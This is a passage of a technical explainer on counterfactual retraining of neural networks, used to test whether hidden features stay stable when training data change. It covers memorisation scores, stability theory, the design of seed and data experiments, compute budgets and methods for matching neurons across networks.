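# Counterfactual simulation of training: testing whether a network's hidden features are stable enough to generalise

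## What the test asks and why stability bears on generalisation

Counterfactual simulation of training tests how much the inner workings of a trained neural network depend on particular items in its training data. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them according to its weights and passes on a new list. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. A feature is a quantity that the network computes in a hidden layer. It can be the value of a single unit (a neuron), a direction in the space of the layer's values (its activations), or a small group of these. In a network that sorts photographs, one feature might be large whenever the picture contains fur, while another might be large for a single photograph of a dog and almost nothing else.

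The weights come from training, which starts with random weights and a training set, a collection of examples that each pair an input with the right answer, or label. A procedure called gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, a number measuring how wrong the network's answers are. Nobody specifies the features. They form because they help to lower the loss. The fur feature and the one-dog feature can both do that, but only the fur feature will help on new photographs.

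The test distinguishes such features by checking whether each would still be there if the training set had been slightly different. If we remove the dog photograph and retrain, the fur feature should reappear, since thousands of other pictures have fur in them, but the one-dog feature should not. The reference run is the training run that produced the network under test, and a counterfactual run repeats it on a deliberately altered training set. Feature stability is how closely a feature of the reference run reappears in counterfactual runs. Retraining measures stability directly, while other methods estimate it from one trained network with less computation.

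This test differs from two published methods with similar names. Chatterjee and Mishchenko (2019), in *Circuit-Based Intrinsic Methods to Detect Overfitting*, used the name Counterfactual Simulation (CFS) for a procedure that flips signals inside one trained model, without retraining it, wherever they take a value that very few training examples produce, and measures how much training accuracy falls. "Counterfactual simulation training", from Hase and Potts (2026), *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, is meant to make the written reasoning of language models a truer guide to their answers.

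### Generalisation and memorisation

A network generalises when it does well on examples it did not train on. The usual measure of failure is the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on the training set and on new data from the same source. A network that labels every training image correctly and 86% of new ones has a gap of 14 percentage points.

Memorisation is harder to define. Several earlier works equated it with the generalisation gap, a definition that the survey *SoK* (2023) calls dated. The gap is an average, so it cannot show which examples a model has memorised, and memorising certain examples can improve performance on new data. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) defines memorisation for individual examples. A learning procedure memorises an example's label if the model gives that label after training on the full set, but would be unlikely to give it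 after training on the same set without the example. The memorisation score is the difference between the probabilities of giving the label in these two cases. Suppose 95 of 100 networks label a photograph correctly when it was in their training set, and only 20 of 100 do so when it was not. The score is 0.95 minus 0.20, or 0.75. This definition already includes a counterfactual about training, but it concerns only the network's output, not its hidden layers.

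Memorising can help because real data have a long tail of rare cases. If the training set has only one picture of an unusual dog breed, there is no common pattern to learn, but a model that stores the picture may still classify the next dog of that breed correctly. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) adds that a useful rare example can be statistically indistinguishable from a mislabelled one, so a training procedure must also memorise some useless examples to get close to the best achievable accuracy. A feature that depends on a single training example is therefore suspect, but not necessarily a fault.

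### The random-label puzzle

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made these questions pressing with *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image classifiers twice, once on the true labels and once on labels assigned at random. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a network with about 1.65 million weights and no explicit safeguards against overfitting reached 100% training accuracy in both cases. On new pictures it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, about chance, after training on the random ones. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels without any tuning for the purpose. Networks could also fit pictures made of pure noise. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones.

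Network size, architecture and training procedure were the same in both cases, so none of them can by itself explain why one network generalised and the other did not. This was a problem for classical theory, which bounds the generalisation gap by the richness of the family of functions a model can represent. If that family can fit any labelling, the bound is too weak to exclude a gap of any size. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) cite both negative and encouraging later results, and consider it still unclear whether such classical explanations apply to practical networks.

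Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, point out that decision trees behave the same way and that nobody finds this mysterious. A tree sorts the training set into ever smaller groups of similar examples. If the labels follow no pattern, it keeps splitting until each example is in its own group, which makes the tree larger. In Chatterjee and Mishchenko's experiments with handwritten digits, trees fitted to true labels had about 14,000 nodes each, and trees fitted to shuffled labels had about 70,000. Chatterjee and Zielinski propose that gradient descent does something similar, using patterns shared by many examples when they exist and otherwise fitting examples individually. Their evidence rests on how well the gradients of different examples agree. If they are right, two networks with the same perfect training score can differ in how many examples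 support each feature they compute, and removing examples is a natural way to test for this difference.

### Algorithmic stability

Learning theory has an exact version of this idea. Algorithmic stability is the property that a learning procedure's result changes little when one training example is removed or replaced. Let $S = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ be a training set of $n$ examples drawn independently from one source, $A(S)$ the model that procedure $A$ produces from it, and $\ell(A(S), z)$ that model's loss on an example $z$. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, adapting a notion due to Bousquet and Elisseeff, call $A$ $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable if, for every two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in at most one example, and for every $z$,

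$$\mathbb{E}_A\big[\ell(A(S), z) - \ell(A(S'), z)\big] \le \varepsilon .$$

The average $\mathbb{E}_A$ runs over the random choices within training, such as the order of the examples.

A short argument connects this to the generalisation gap. For each $i$, draw a fresh example $z_i'$ from the same source, and write $S^{(i)}$ for the training set with $z_i'$ in the place of $z_i$. To measure loss on new data, train on $S$ and test on $z_i'$, which played no part in the training. Now exchange the names of $z_i$ and $z_i'$. Both came from the same source, so the exchange alters no average, but it turns "train on $S$, test on $z_i'$" into "train on $S^{(i)}$, test on $z_i$". Subtract the training loss and the result is

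$$\text{expected gap} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\ell(A(S^{(i)}), z_i) - \ell(A(S), z_i)\Big)\right].$$

Each term compares two models on the same example, one trained without it and one trained with it. If the procedure is $\varepsilon$-uniformly stable, each term is at most $\varepsilon$ on average, so the expected gap is also at most $\varepsilon$.

The equation holds whether or not training is stable. Chatterjee and Zielinski prove that the expected generalisation gap equals average stability, which is the average amount by which the loss on an example is lower because that example was in the training set. This is very nearly the memorisation score, measured in loss instead of accuracy and averaged over the whole training set.

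Uniform stability is easier to work with than the average kind, but it is a poor fit for the random-label puzzle. As Zhang and colleagues observed in 2016, it is a property of the procedure alone and takes no account of the labels, so it gives the same $\varepsilon$ to the network that generalised and to the one that did not. And that $\varepsilon$ has to be large: leave a randomly labelled example out of the training set and the loss on it shoots up. Hardt and colleagues did prove that gradient descent is uniformly stable if it is short enough. Their argument follows two runs on training sets that differ in one example. When each step uses one example picked at random, the runs see the same data at every step except when the differing example comes up, which has probability $1/n$. For convex losses (bowl-shaped, unlike those of deep networks) that meet certain smoothness conditions, this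 gives

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t ,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the size of step $t$, $T$ the number of steps and $L$ a limit on how steeply the loss can change. More data tighten the bound and longer training loosens it. Chatterjee and Zielinski object that practitioners train for long enough to memorise random labels, which puts them outside the range where such a guarantee is informative. Taken to its limit, they add, the argument recommends not training at all.

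Average stability does depend on the labels, but it is defined over all the training sets one might have drawn, and a developer normally has only one. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) note in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* that stability measured on a single training set does not by itself bound the expected gap, because other training sets from the same source might be much less stable. They therefore compute a region that is certain to contain every model the training procedure could reach if someone replaced up to $k$ of the examples, and derive from it a bound that holds with high probability. The method assumes little about the procedure, but the region tends to grow with depth and training time, which loosens the bounds. They tested it only on small networks and on classifiers trained on top of larger models. Zhao (2026) also cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence*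 that uniform stability can be too strong a demand for modern networks, and that stability bounds may not account for all the differences in generalisation that experimenters find. The theory therefore gives a good reason to examine stability in a deep network of ordinary size, but it does not provide a usable guarantee that the network will generalise.

### From the whole model to a single feature

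All of this concerns the loss of the whole model. The proof doesn't cover hidden layers, so it doesn't show that a stable feature generalises. The test relies on extending the result to features. Chatterjee and Zielinski make the same extension in a footnote, where they remark, explicitly informally, that features that generalise better change less when the training set changes slightly.

The extension is plausible, but it can fail in either direction. A model's loss can be stable while its features are not, since two networks may reach nearly the same predictions through different internal computations. Zhao makes a related point about weights, which can differ greatly between two models with almost identical predictions. Conversely, a feature may vary widely from run to run with little effect on the output, because the later layers give it almost no weight. Even a perfectly stable feature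 can fail if conditions change after training. The relevance of a finding about one feature to the network's performance therefore depends on how much the output relies on that feature.

A model small enough to solve by hand shows why the extension is still attractive. Chatterjee and Zielinski fit the linear model $y = w \cdot x$, with six inputs and six weights, to four training examples and hold out a fifth example for testing. In their "real" dataset, each example has a private input that is nonzero only for that example, and all the examples share a common input. The first example is $x = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1)$ with answer 1, the second is $x = (0, -1, 0, 0, 0, -1)$ with answer $-1$, and so on. The held-out example is $(0, 0, 0, 0, -1, -1)$ with answer $-1$. In the "random" dataset, the common input is always zero, leaving only the private inputs. The model has no hidden layer, so each weighted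 input stands in for a feature.

Gradient descent starts with all weights at zero. In the "real" dataset, each example updates its own private weight and the common weight. The four examples are symmetrical, so the common weight receives four equal updates for every one that a private weight receives, and it stays four times as large throughout. Training ends when every example is fitted exactly, which requires each private weight and the common weight to add up to 1. The private weights are therefore 0.2 and the common weight is 0.8. Without the first example, the common weight receives only three updates for every one that a private weight receives, so it ends at 0.75 and the remaining private weights end at 0.25. In the "random" dataset, each private weight has to fit its example alone, so it goes to 1.

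| | "Real", all four | "Real", first removed | "Random", all four | "Random", first removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private weight of the first example | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Private weights of the other three | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Common weight | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction for the first example (answer 1) | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction for the held-out example (answer −1) | −0.8 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |

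Removing one example eliminates its private weight but barely changes the common weight. Only the common weight helps with the held-out example, because that example's private input never occurred in training. In this case, the stable feature is the one that generalises.

The equation for the gap also holds for these numbers if the loss is half the squared error, as in Chatterjee and Zielinski. In the "real" dataset, the training loss is zero and the held-out loss is half of 0.2², or 0.02, so the gap is 0.02. Replacing the first example with the held-out one and retraining on these four examples again gives a common weight of 0.8. The model then predicts 0.8 for the example that was removed, so the loss on that example rises from zero to 0.02, which equals the gap. In the "random" dataset, the gap and the rise in loss are both 0.5.

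In the bottom row of the table, the held-out prediction for the "random" dataset is 0 both before and after the removal. This prediction is perfectly stable but useless. The instability appears only in the prediction for the removed example, which drops from 1 to 0, so you would miss it if you compared the two models only on other examples.

Chatterjee and Zielinski extend the example to hidden features by adding a layer with two neurons. One neuron receives only the private inputs, so it can only memorise. The other also receives the common input. When all weights start at 0.01 and the model trains on the "real" dataset, the weight on the neuron with the common input grows much faster and the model generalises well. The test should catch features like the memorising neuron, because its value on a given example depends heavily on whether that example was in the training set. If the memorising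 neuron has a head start of 0.1 or 0.2, the other neuron still dominates, but with a large enough head start the memorising neuron dominates and the model generalises poorly. In a real network the starting weights are random, so two runs on identical data already differ in their features. Every counterfactual run therefore mixes this seed noise with the effects of changing the training set.

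## Planning the retraining runs: what to change and how many networks to train

The first decision is what to change in the training set. Training enough networks will average out seed noise, but it won't help if the change tests the wrong question.

### Choosing the alteration

The most direct test is to leave out one example and retrain. This shows whether a feature depends on that example, so it is useful when someone already suspects that it does, as with the one-dog feature. It can miss a feature that depends on two near-identical photographs, because the network may still learn the feature when only one of them is removed. Each additional example tested needs its own set of runs.

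Random subsets cover all the examples at once, because each example is missing from some of the subsets. But a network trained on a subset has seen less data as well as different data. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang measured how much this lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy on new photographs was 75.9% after training on the full set and 72.3% after training on random 70% subsets. If a feature of the full-data network is missing from the subset networks, it may have depended on the omitted examples, or it may only form when there are enough examples of any kind.

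Swapping examples avoids this confusion because the training set keeps its size. We replace a share of the examples with the same number of fresh ones from the same source, just as the stability argument above replaces $z_i$ with $z_i'$. We can swap the whole set to test whether the feature would form from any sample of the source, or swap 2% to test whether it survives a slight change. We must hold back the fresh examples before training the reference run. If that run used all the available data, we must either collect more or accept the confusion that comes with subsets.

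Removing a whole group or source, such as one class of pictures or one hospital's scans, shows whether a feature depends on that group. It also shrinks the training set, so it needs a control that removes the same number of examples at random. Feldman and Zhang ran this control on ImageNet. Removing the 32% of examples with memorisation scores of at least 0.3 lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6 points, so most of the loss came from having fewer training examples.

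Corrupting labels checks the test itself. A network can fit random labels only by memorising them, so a sound procedure should flag the features that do the memorising. Corruption also works well with training on subsets. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) corrupted 10% of the labels and trained on random subsets, so each corrupted example was in some subsets but not others. This allowed every corrupted example to be scored without a separate retraining run for each.

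### Separating the data effect from seed noise

If we swap 2% of the data, retrain once and find that a hidden layer looks quite different, we learn very little until we know how much of the difference comes from the random seed. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. Their accuracies ranged from 84.4% to 85.9%, but the average pair scored just 0.44 for similarity in the last layer, where 1 means that two networks arrange the test pictures in the same way. Similarity fell by a comparable amount when networks were trained on entirely separate pictures of the same ten classes.

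Predictions show a similar pattern. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks that differed in their starting weights, the order of the data, the data themselves (two disjoint halves), or both data and starting weights. They then measured how often each pair disagreed on new pictures. For networks with a 10% error rate, their results correspond to disagreement on roughly 10 to 11% of pictures when the data differed, and 8 to 10% when the data were the same. So even replacing the whole training set added little to the disagreement between networks trained on the same data.

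The remedy is to cross several versions of the data with several seeds, where a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. Let $N_{d,r}$ be the network trained on data version $d$ with seed $r$, and let $s$ be a score of how similar two networks' hidden layers are (the next section compares the candidates). Then

$$\text{data effect} = \underset{d,\ r\neq r'}{\text{mean}}\ s(N_{d,r},N_{d,r'})\;-\;\underset{d\neq d',\ r\neq r'}{\text{mean}}\ s(N_{d,r},N_{d',r'}).$$

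The data effect is the mean similarity between runs on the same data minus the mean similarity between runs on different data. If the two means are 0.62 and 0.58, the data effect is 0.04, and most of the layer's instability comes from the seeds. Someone who measured only the 0.58 might wrongly blame the data for that instability.

To measure the data effect for a single feature of the reference run, we take how well it reappears in repeat runs on the original data and subtract how well it reappears in runs on altered data. A feature that reappears poorly in both has a data effect near zero, but it is not stable because it depends on the seed.

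Both means in the formula leave out pairs that share a seed. Two runs with the same data and the same seed would be near copies, so every same-data pair has different seeds, and the different-data pairs must too if the two means are to be comparable. Four data versions and four seeds give 16 networks and 120 pairs. Of these, 24 share their data, 72 differ in both data and seed, and 24 differ in data but share a seed. The last 24 help to test whether sharing a seed makes networks more alike.

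Johnson and Zhang (2023), in *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*, used a crossed design to study predictions. They trained eight networks on each of four disjoint CIFAR training sets of 4,000 examples, and four networks on each of four ImageNet sets of 120,000. To isolate the effect of the data, they averaged the predictions of all networks trained on the same set and compared the averages between sets, which removes most of the seed noise. Predictions can be averaged because the output for "cat" means the same thing in every network. Hidden layers call for pairwise comparison instead, because neuron 17 can represent different things in different networks.

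They also found that when the learning rate (the size of the training steps) stayed constant to the end of a run, larger rates increased the disagreement between seeds but hardly changed the effect of the data. Shrinking the rate towards zero, or averaging the weights over the last stretch of training, reduces this noise.

A crossed design can also show whether seed and data interact. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) studies agents trained to act in small grid worlds. It uses an analysis of variance to separate the effects of seed, test map, and the interaction between them (particular seeds suiting particular maps) from leftover noise. With data versions in place of maps, the interaction would show whether a feature survives the alteration under some seeds but not others.

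### Whether to share the initialisation

Starting the reference run and the counterfactual run from the same random weights does little to ensure that differences between them come only from the data. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a network, disturbed one copy slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. On CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the copies reach different solutions, and earlier and larger disturbances left their hidden layers less alike. The same disturbance had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. A changed training set disturbs the run from its first steps, when training is most sensitive to small changes.

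Mehrer and colleagues' experiment illustrates this, because it compared pairs of networks that shared starting weights but were trained on separate pictures. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments too, networks trained on different data disagreed roughly as often when they shared starting weights as when they didn't.

Fixing the initialisation also leaves other sources of seed noise in place. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of small language models' loss between runs was 0.0082 when both initialisation and data order varied, 0.0076 when only initialisation varied and 0.0072 when only data order varied. Each figure is rough because it comes from five models, but varying either source alone seems to produce most of the variation seen when both vary.

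One recent result is more favourable to sharing. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) retrained an image generator 24 times with every seed fixed, leaving only rounding differences between parallel processors. The final weights typically differed by 5 to 6% of their overall size, yet a common image-quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.047, compared with 0.438 when all the seeds varied. But that score describes a whole set of generated images, so it doesn't establish whether the hidden features stayed the same.

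A reasonable compromise is to use the same list of seeds for every version of the data. If networks trained on different data are more alike when they share a seed, comparisons within a seed will be more precise and need fewer runs. If they aren't, we lose nothing. We should avoid using a single initialisation for the whole experiment, since the result might hold only for that starting point. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) likewise recommends randomising as many sources of variation as possible, to make the runs less correlated.

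Swapping an example for a fresh one has a practical advantage over deleting it, because the fresh example can take the old one's place in the training order. Deleting an example usually makes the shuffling program produce a completely different order from the same seed.

Branching off later, when training has become less sensitive, would keep the runs closer together, but the shared part of training would already have included the example under test. Both branches would then contain any feature that the example had helped to form by that point.

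### Scoring every example at once

The number of runs depends mostly on whether we want a score for each training example or one for the network as a whole. The score for each example is the expensive one. With $A$ and $S$ as before, the memorisation score of example $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, is

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i],$$

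where $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without example $i$, and $h$ is a network produced by a run with random seeds. Estimating this directly with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ runs for every example. For 50,000 examples and $\sigma = 0.1$, that makes 100 runs each, or about five million in all.

Feldman and Zhang reduced this to a few thousand by making every network count towards the score of every example:

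1. Choose a subset size $m$ and a number of runs $t$. They used 70% of the data, with 4,000 runs for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet.
2. Draw $t$ random subsets of size $m$ and train one network on each.
3. For example $i$, sort the networks into those that trained with it and those that did not. With 4,000 runs, there are about 2,800 with it and 1,200 without.
4. Find the fraction in each group that labels the example correctly, and subtract the fraction without from the fraction with.
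5. Repeat the sorting and subtraction for every other example, using the same networks.

The networks in both groups are trained on the same number of examples, so a difference between the groups can't be due to one having less data. But the result describes training on only 70% of the data. Larger subsets would be closer to full training, but fewer networks would then lack any given example.

Let $p$ be the smaller of the included and excluded fractions, here 0.3. Feldman and Zhang prove that the expected squared error of each score is at most

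$$\frac{1}{pt}+\frac{1}{(1-p)t}+\frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}.$$

The fractions $1/(pt)$ and $1/((1-p)t)$ come from estimating a probability from a limited number of networks in each group. The exponential accounts for the risk that too few networks include or exclude the example. With 4,000 runs the exponential is negligible and the sum is $1/1200 + 1/2800 \approx 0.0012$. Its square root is about 0.035, and this holds for every example at once. With 100 runs the sum is $0.033 + 0.014 + 0.077 \approx 0.124$, and the square root is about 0.35, which is too large to be informative about a score that mostly lies between 0 and 1.

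The bound is looser than it needs to be. A yes-or-no outcome has a variance of at most 1/4. The proof also uses half the runs for each of the two probabilities, while in practice every run serves for both. Allowing for this halves the error at large $t$ and reduces it further at small $t$:

| Runs on 70% subsets | Networks without a given example | Square root of the bound | Largest standard error, calculated directly |
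|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 500 | about 150 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | about 300 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| 4,000 | about 1,200 | 0.035 | 0.017 |

An error of 0.11 is still too large for picking single examples out of 50,000, since many would get high scores by chance. But a hundred runs can be enough to estimate the average score of a group. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) reports that examples containing a rare digit had high memorisation scores on average, based on 100 models trained on 80% subsets.

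To apply the method to a feature, we replace "labels the example correctly" with a score between 0 and 1 for how well the feature reappears in each network. The subtraction then gives the influence of each training example on the feature. The bound still holds, because a score between 0 and 1 also has a variance of at most 1/4. The method finds features that depend heavily on one example. If thousands of examples support a feature, the influence of any one of them will be far below 0.035, and the runs won't detect it.

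The highest of many noisy scores also tend to be overestimates. Feldman and Zhang searched CIFAR-100 twice, with 2,000 runs each time, for training examples that raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 0.15. The searches found 1,095 and 1,062 such pairs, and about 82% of each list appeared in the other. Anyone who selects a training example this way should confirm its effect with new leave-one-out runs.

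### Why an averaged score needs fewer runs

A score for a whole layer, or for a feature that many examples share, is already an average over thousands of examples within each network. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) shows how much this kind of averaging reduces the variation in accuracy between runs. Jordan trained a network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with different seeds. One test picture was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. Both were correct in 21.83% of runs, close to the 21.97% expected if the two results were independent. Over 10,000 nearly independent pictures, the random variation mostly cancels out. The standard deviation between runs is about 48 percentage points for a single picture's result, but only 0.15 points for overall accuracy.

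This near-independence held only after long training. After four passes through the data, the spread in accuracy was 0.56 points, compared with the 0.22 expected under independence. It may not hold for hidden features either, and some averaged quantities vary far more than accuracy does. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% over ten seeds for a measure of how provably resistant a network is to small changes in its input, and contrasts this with 0.1% for accuracy in an earlier study. Estimating the spread of the similarity score therefore requires a pilot that measures that score directly.

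*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds. We use the pilot to estimate $s$, the standard deviation across seeds of the difference between the two conditions, and we choose $\Delta$, the smallest difference worth detecting. The standard formula gives roughly $8s^2/\Delta^2$ seeds for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level. If $s$ is 0.04, we need about 32 seeds to detect a difference of 0.02, and about eight to detect a difference of 0.04, plus a few to allow for the small sample.

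The number of networks matters here, not the number of pairs. Ten networks give 45 pairs, but each network appears in nine of them, so one odd network affects nine scores. If all the variation comes from some networks being generally less typical than others, the true standard error of the mean is three times what we would get by treating the 45 pairs as independent. A simple remedy is to resample whole networks instead of pairs when computing the uncertainty.

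Runs that share a seed are not independent. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses 125 language-model runs, made by giving each of 25 initial training runs five versions of further training. The analysis keeps one version from each initial run, which leaves 25 independent runs.

Data versions need replication as well. Four versions with eight seeds each give 32 networks but only four samples of the data, and training more seeds cannot make up for having so few versions. Dufour and colleagues found the same limit when drawing images from trained networks. Retraining their image generator changed its quality score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from a fixed network did, so drawing more images from one network could not show how the next would score. Larger models and longer training did little to reduce the spread between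 networks, which stayed at about 1 to 2% of the score.

### A worked budget for a small image network

Training is much faster now than it was in Feldman and Zhang's experiments. Their CIFAR-100 network took about 90 seconds for each of 160 passes through the data, or four hours in all, so 4,000 networks would take up to 16,000 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) introduced a much faster recipe for a small network, and two recent papers report similar run times for it. *Muon with Nesterov Momentum* (2026) reports 4.9 seconds a run and 93.76% accuracy, with a spread of 0.12 points over 50 seeds. In *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (2026), a run took 3.7 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

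Suppose we hold back 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and train the reference run on the other 40,000. We then make ten altered versions of this training set, each with a different 1,000 pictures swapped for 1,000 of those held back. The table shows how long the runs take on one GPU at 4 seconds each, and at 5 minutes each for a more conventional network.

| Stage | Networks | At 4 seconds each | At 5 minutes each |
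|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: original data and one swapped version, 10 seeds each | 20 | 1.3 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| Swaps: original and ten altered versions, 10 seeds each | 110 | 7 minutes | 9 hours |
| One group removed, and as many random pictures removed, 10 seeds each | 20 | 1.3 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| 10% of labels corrupted, 10 seeds | 10 | 40 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Scores for every example: 70% subsets | 4,000 | 4.4 hours | 14 days |
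| Confirmation: five suspects left out in turn and the original data, 100 seeds each | 600 | 40 minutes | 2 days |

The first four stages are enough for features that many examples share. They require 160 networks, which take about 11 minutes to train at the faster speed of 4 seconds each. Most of the remaining networks are for scoring individual examples. Computing those scores by leaving out each of the 40,000 pictures in turn would take four million runs, or about 185 days even at the faster speed.

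If money is short, the subset runs are the stage to cut. Freezing the hidden layers and retraining only the last one is not a substitute for full retraining. It made training 720 times faster for Feldman and Zhang, but it found only 38 examples with memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 from full retraining, because most of the memorising had already happened in the frozen layers.

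Counterfactual runs have to repeat the reference run's training procedure, so each takes about as long as the reference run did. The 4-second figure therefore applies only if the reference run also used the fast recipe. That recipe passes through the data just eight times, and a network trained so briefly may memorise much less than one trained for 160 passes.

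## Matching features across networks and scoring their stability

Before we can score the similarity of two hidden layers, we have to decide what in one corresponds to what in the other. We can't match neurons by number, because swapping neurons 17 and 40 in a hidden layer, along with the weights into and out of them, doesn't change the network's output. As Li, Yosinski and colleagues point out in *Convergent Learning* (2015), any trained network therefore has many equivalents that differ only in the order of their neurons, and random starting weights favour none of them. If neuron 17 responds to fur in the reference run, the fur neuron in a counterfactual run could have any number. That run might also spread its response to fur over several neurons.

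We therefore have to match features by how they respond to inputs. We feed the same $n$ inputs to both networks and record the activations in two tables, $X$ for the reference run and $Y$ for the counterfactual run, with one row per input and one column per neuron. We then subtract each column's mean from its entries. The measures below vary in which differences between $X$ and $Y$ they ignore.

### Matching single neurons

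The strictest common measure pairs each neuron with one neuron of the other network. Let $x_i$ be the column of neuron $i$ in $X$ and $y_j$ the column of neuron $j$ in $Y$. Their correlation is

$$r_{ij}=\frac{x_i\cdot y_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert y_j\rVert}.$$

One-to-one matching chooses the pairing with the highest total correlation, which standard algorithms find without trying every possibility. Each neuron's stability score is its correlation with its partner. This method ignores only the order of the neurons and the scale of each one's values.

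Li and colleagues trained four networks on the same ImageNet data and varied only the random starting weights, so differences between the networks' features are seed noise. In the first layer, 17% of one network's neurons did not correlate above 0.5 with any neuron in another network. That share rose to 92% in the fourth layer and fell to 75% in the fifth.

Some of the poor matches come from the one-to-one rule. Li and colleagues describe a network that uses six neurons to represent faces where another uses five, so the sixth gets an almost unrelated partner. We could let several neurons share a partner (semi-matching), but this favours wide layers, which contain a good match for almost any neuron. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) constructs two uncorrelated networks that both match a third, wider network perfectly under semi-matching. Its own measure lets a neuron divide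 its match among several partners but gives every neuron in a network the same total weight. This measure scores the wider network at only 0.5 against each of the others, and it also works for layers of different sizes.

A more serious problem is that a network can compute the same information along different axes. Suppose that two neurons in the reference run compute uncorrelated features $a$ and $b$ with equal variance, and that two neurons in the counterfactual run compute

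$$u=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{b-a}{\sqrt2}.$$

If we plot every input as a point with coordinates $a$ and $b$, the second network rotates the axes by 45 degrees but leaves the points in place. The correlation between $a$ and $u$ is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$, and no other pairing has a stronger one. No information is lost, because $(u-v)/\sqrt2$ equals $a$ exactly. With more neurons, the correlations can be much weaker. If a rotation spreads each of 64 such neurons evenly over 64 new ones, no correlation is stronger than 0.125.

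How much features rotate between real networks is partly an empirical question. Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, calls features inherently arbitrary, because an invertible transformation can make a layer unintelligible without changing what the network does. Khosla and Williams respond to arguments of this kind by pointing out that many networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, such as setting negative values to zero, and that this may favour some axes over others. They tested this on image networks trained from different seeds by gradually rotating one network's activations towards random axes. The networks matched best on their original axes, and the match declined steadily with rotation in both early and late layers. Individual neurons therefore reappear across networks more often than expected by chance.

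Small groups of neurons are often a better unit for matching networks than single neurons. Li and colleagues predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in another, and needed an average of only 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. The same method worked poorly in deeper layers, for reasons they did not fully understand.

### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis compares everything that weighted sums of the neurons can express, which is called the subspace they span. It finds the weighted sum of the reference network's neurons and the weighted sum of the counterfactual network's neurons that correlate most strongly. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on:

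$$\rho_i=\max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\,Yv_i),$$

where each $Xw_i$ is uncorrelated with the earlier $Xw_j$, and each $Yv_i$ with the earlier $Yv_j$. In the rotation example, both canonical correlations are 1. The neurons look unstable, but the subspace is perfectly stable.

The measure is unchanged by any invertible linear transformation, including rotations, rescalings and mixtures of neurons. This is reasonable to the extent that the next layer starts by taking weighted sums, which could undo any such transformation.

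For a single feature of the reference run, the equivalent is a linear regression. Let $f$ be the column of the feature's values. We predict it from all the neurons in $Y$ and take the share of its variance that the prediction explains:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\min_b\lVert f-Yb\rVert^2}{\lVert f\rVert^2}.$$

This works for both directions and neurons, and it gives the score between 0 and 1 that the subset method in the previous section needs. If the best single neuron has a correlation of 0.3 with the feature but $R^2$ is 0.95, the counterfactual network has spread the feature over several neurons.

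For a whole layer, the simplest summary is the mean of the $\rho_i$. It gives a direction that carries almost no variation as much weight as one that carries most of it. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, therefore weight each correlation by how much of the layer's activity it accounts for:

$$\rho_{\text{PW}}=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j\lvert h_i\cdot x_j\rvert,$$

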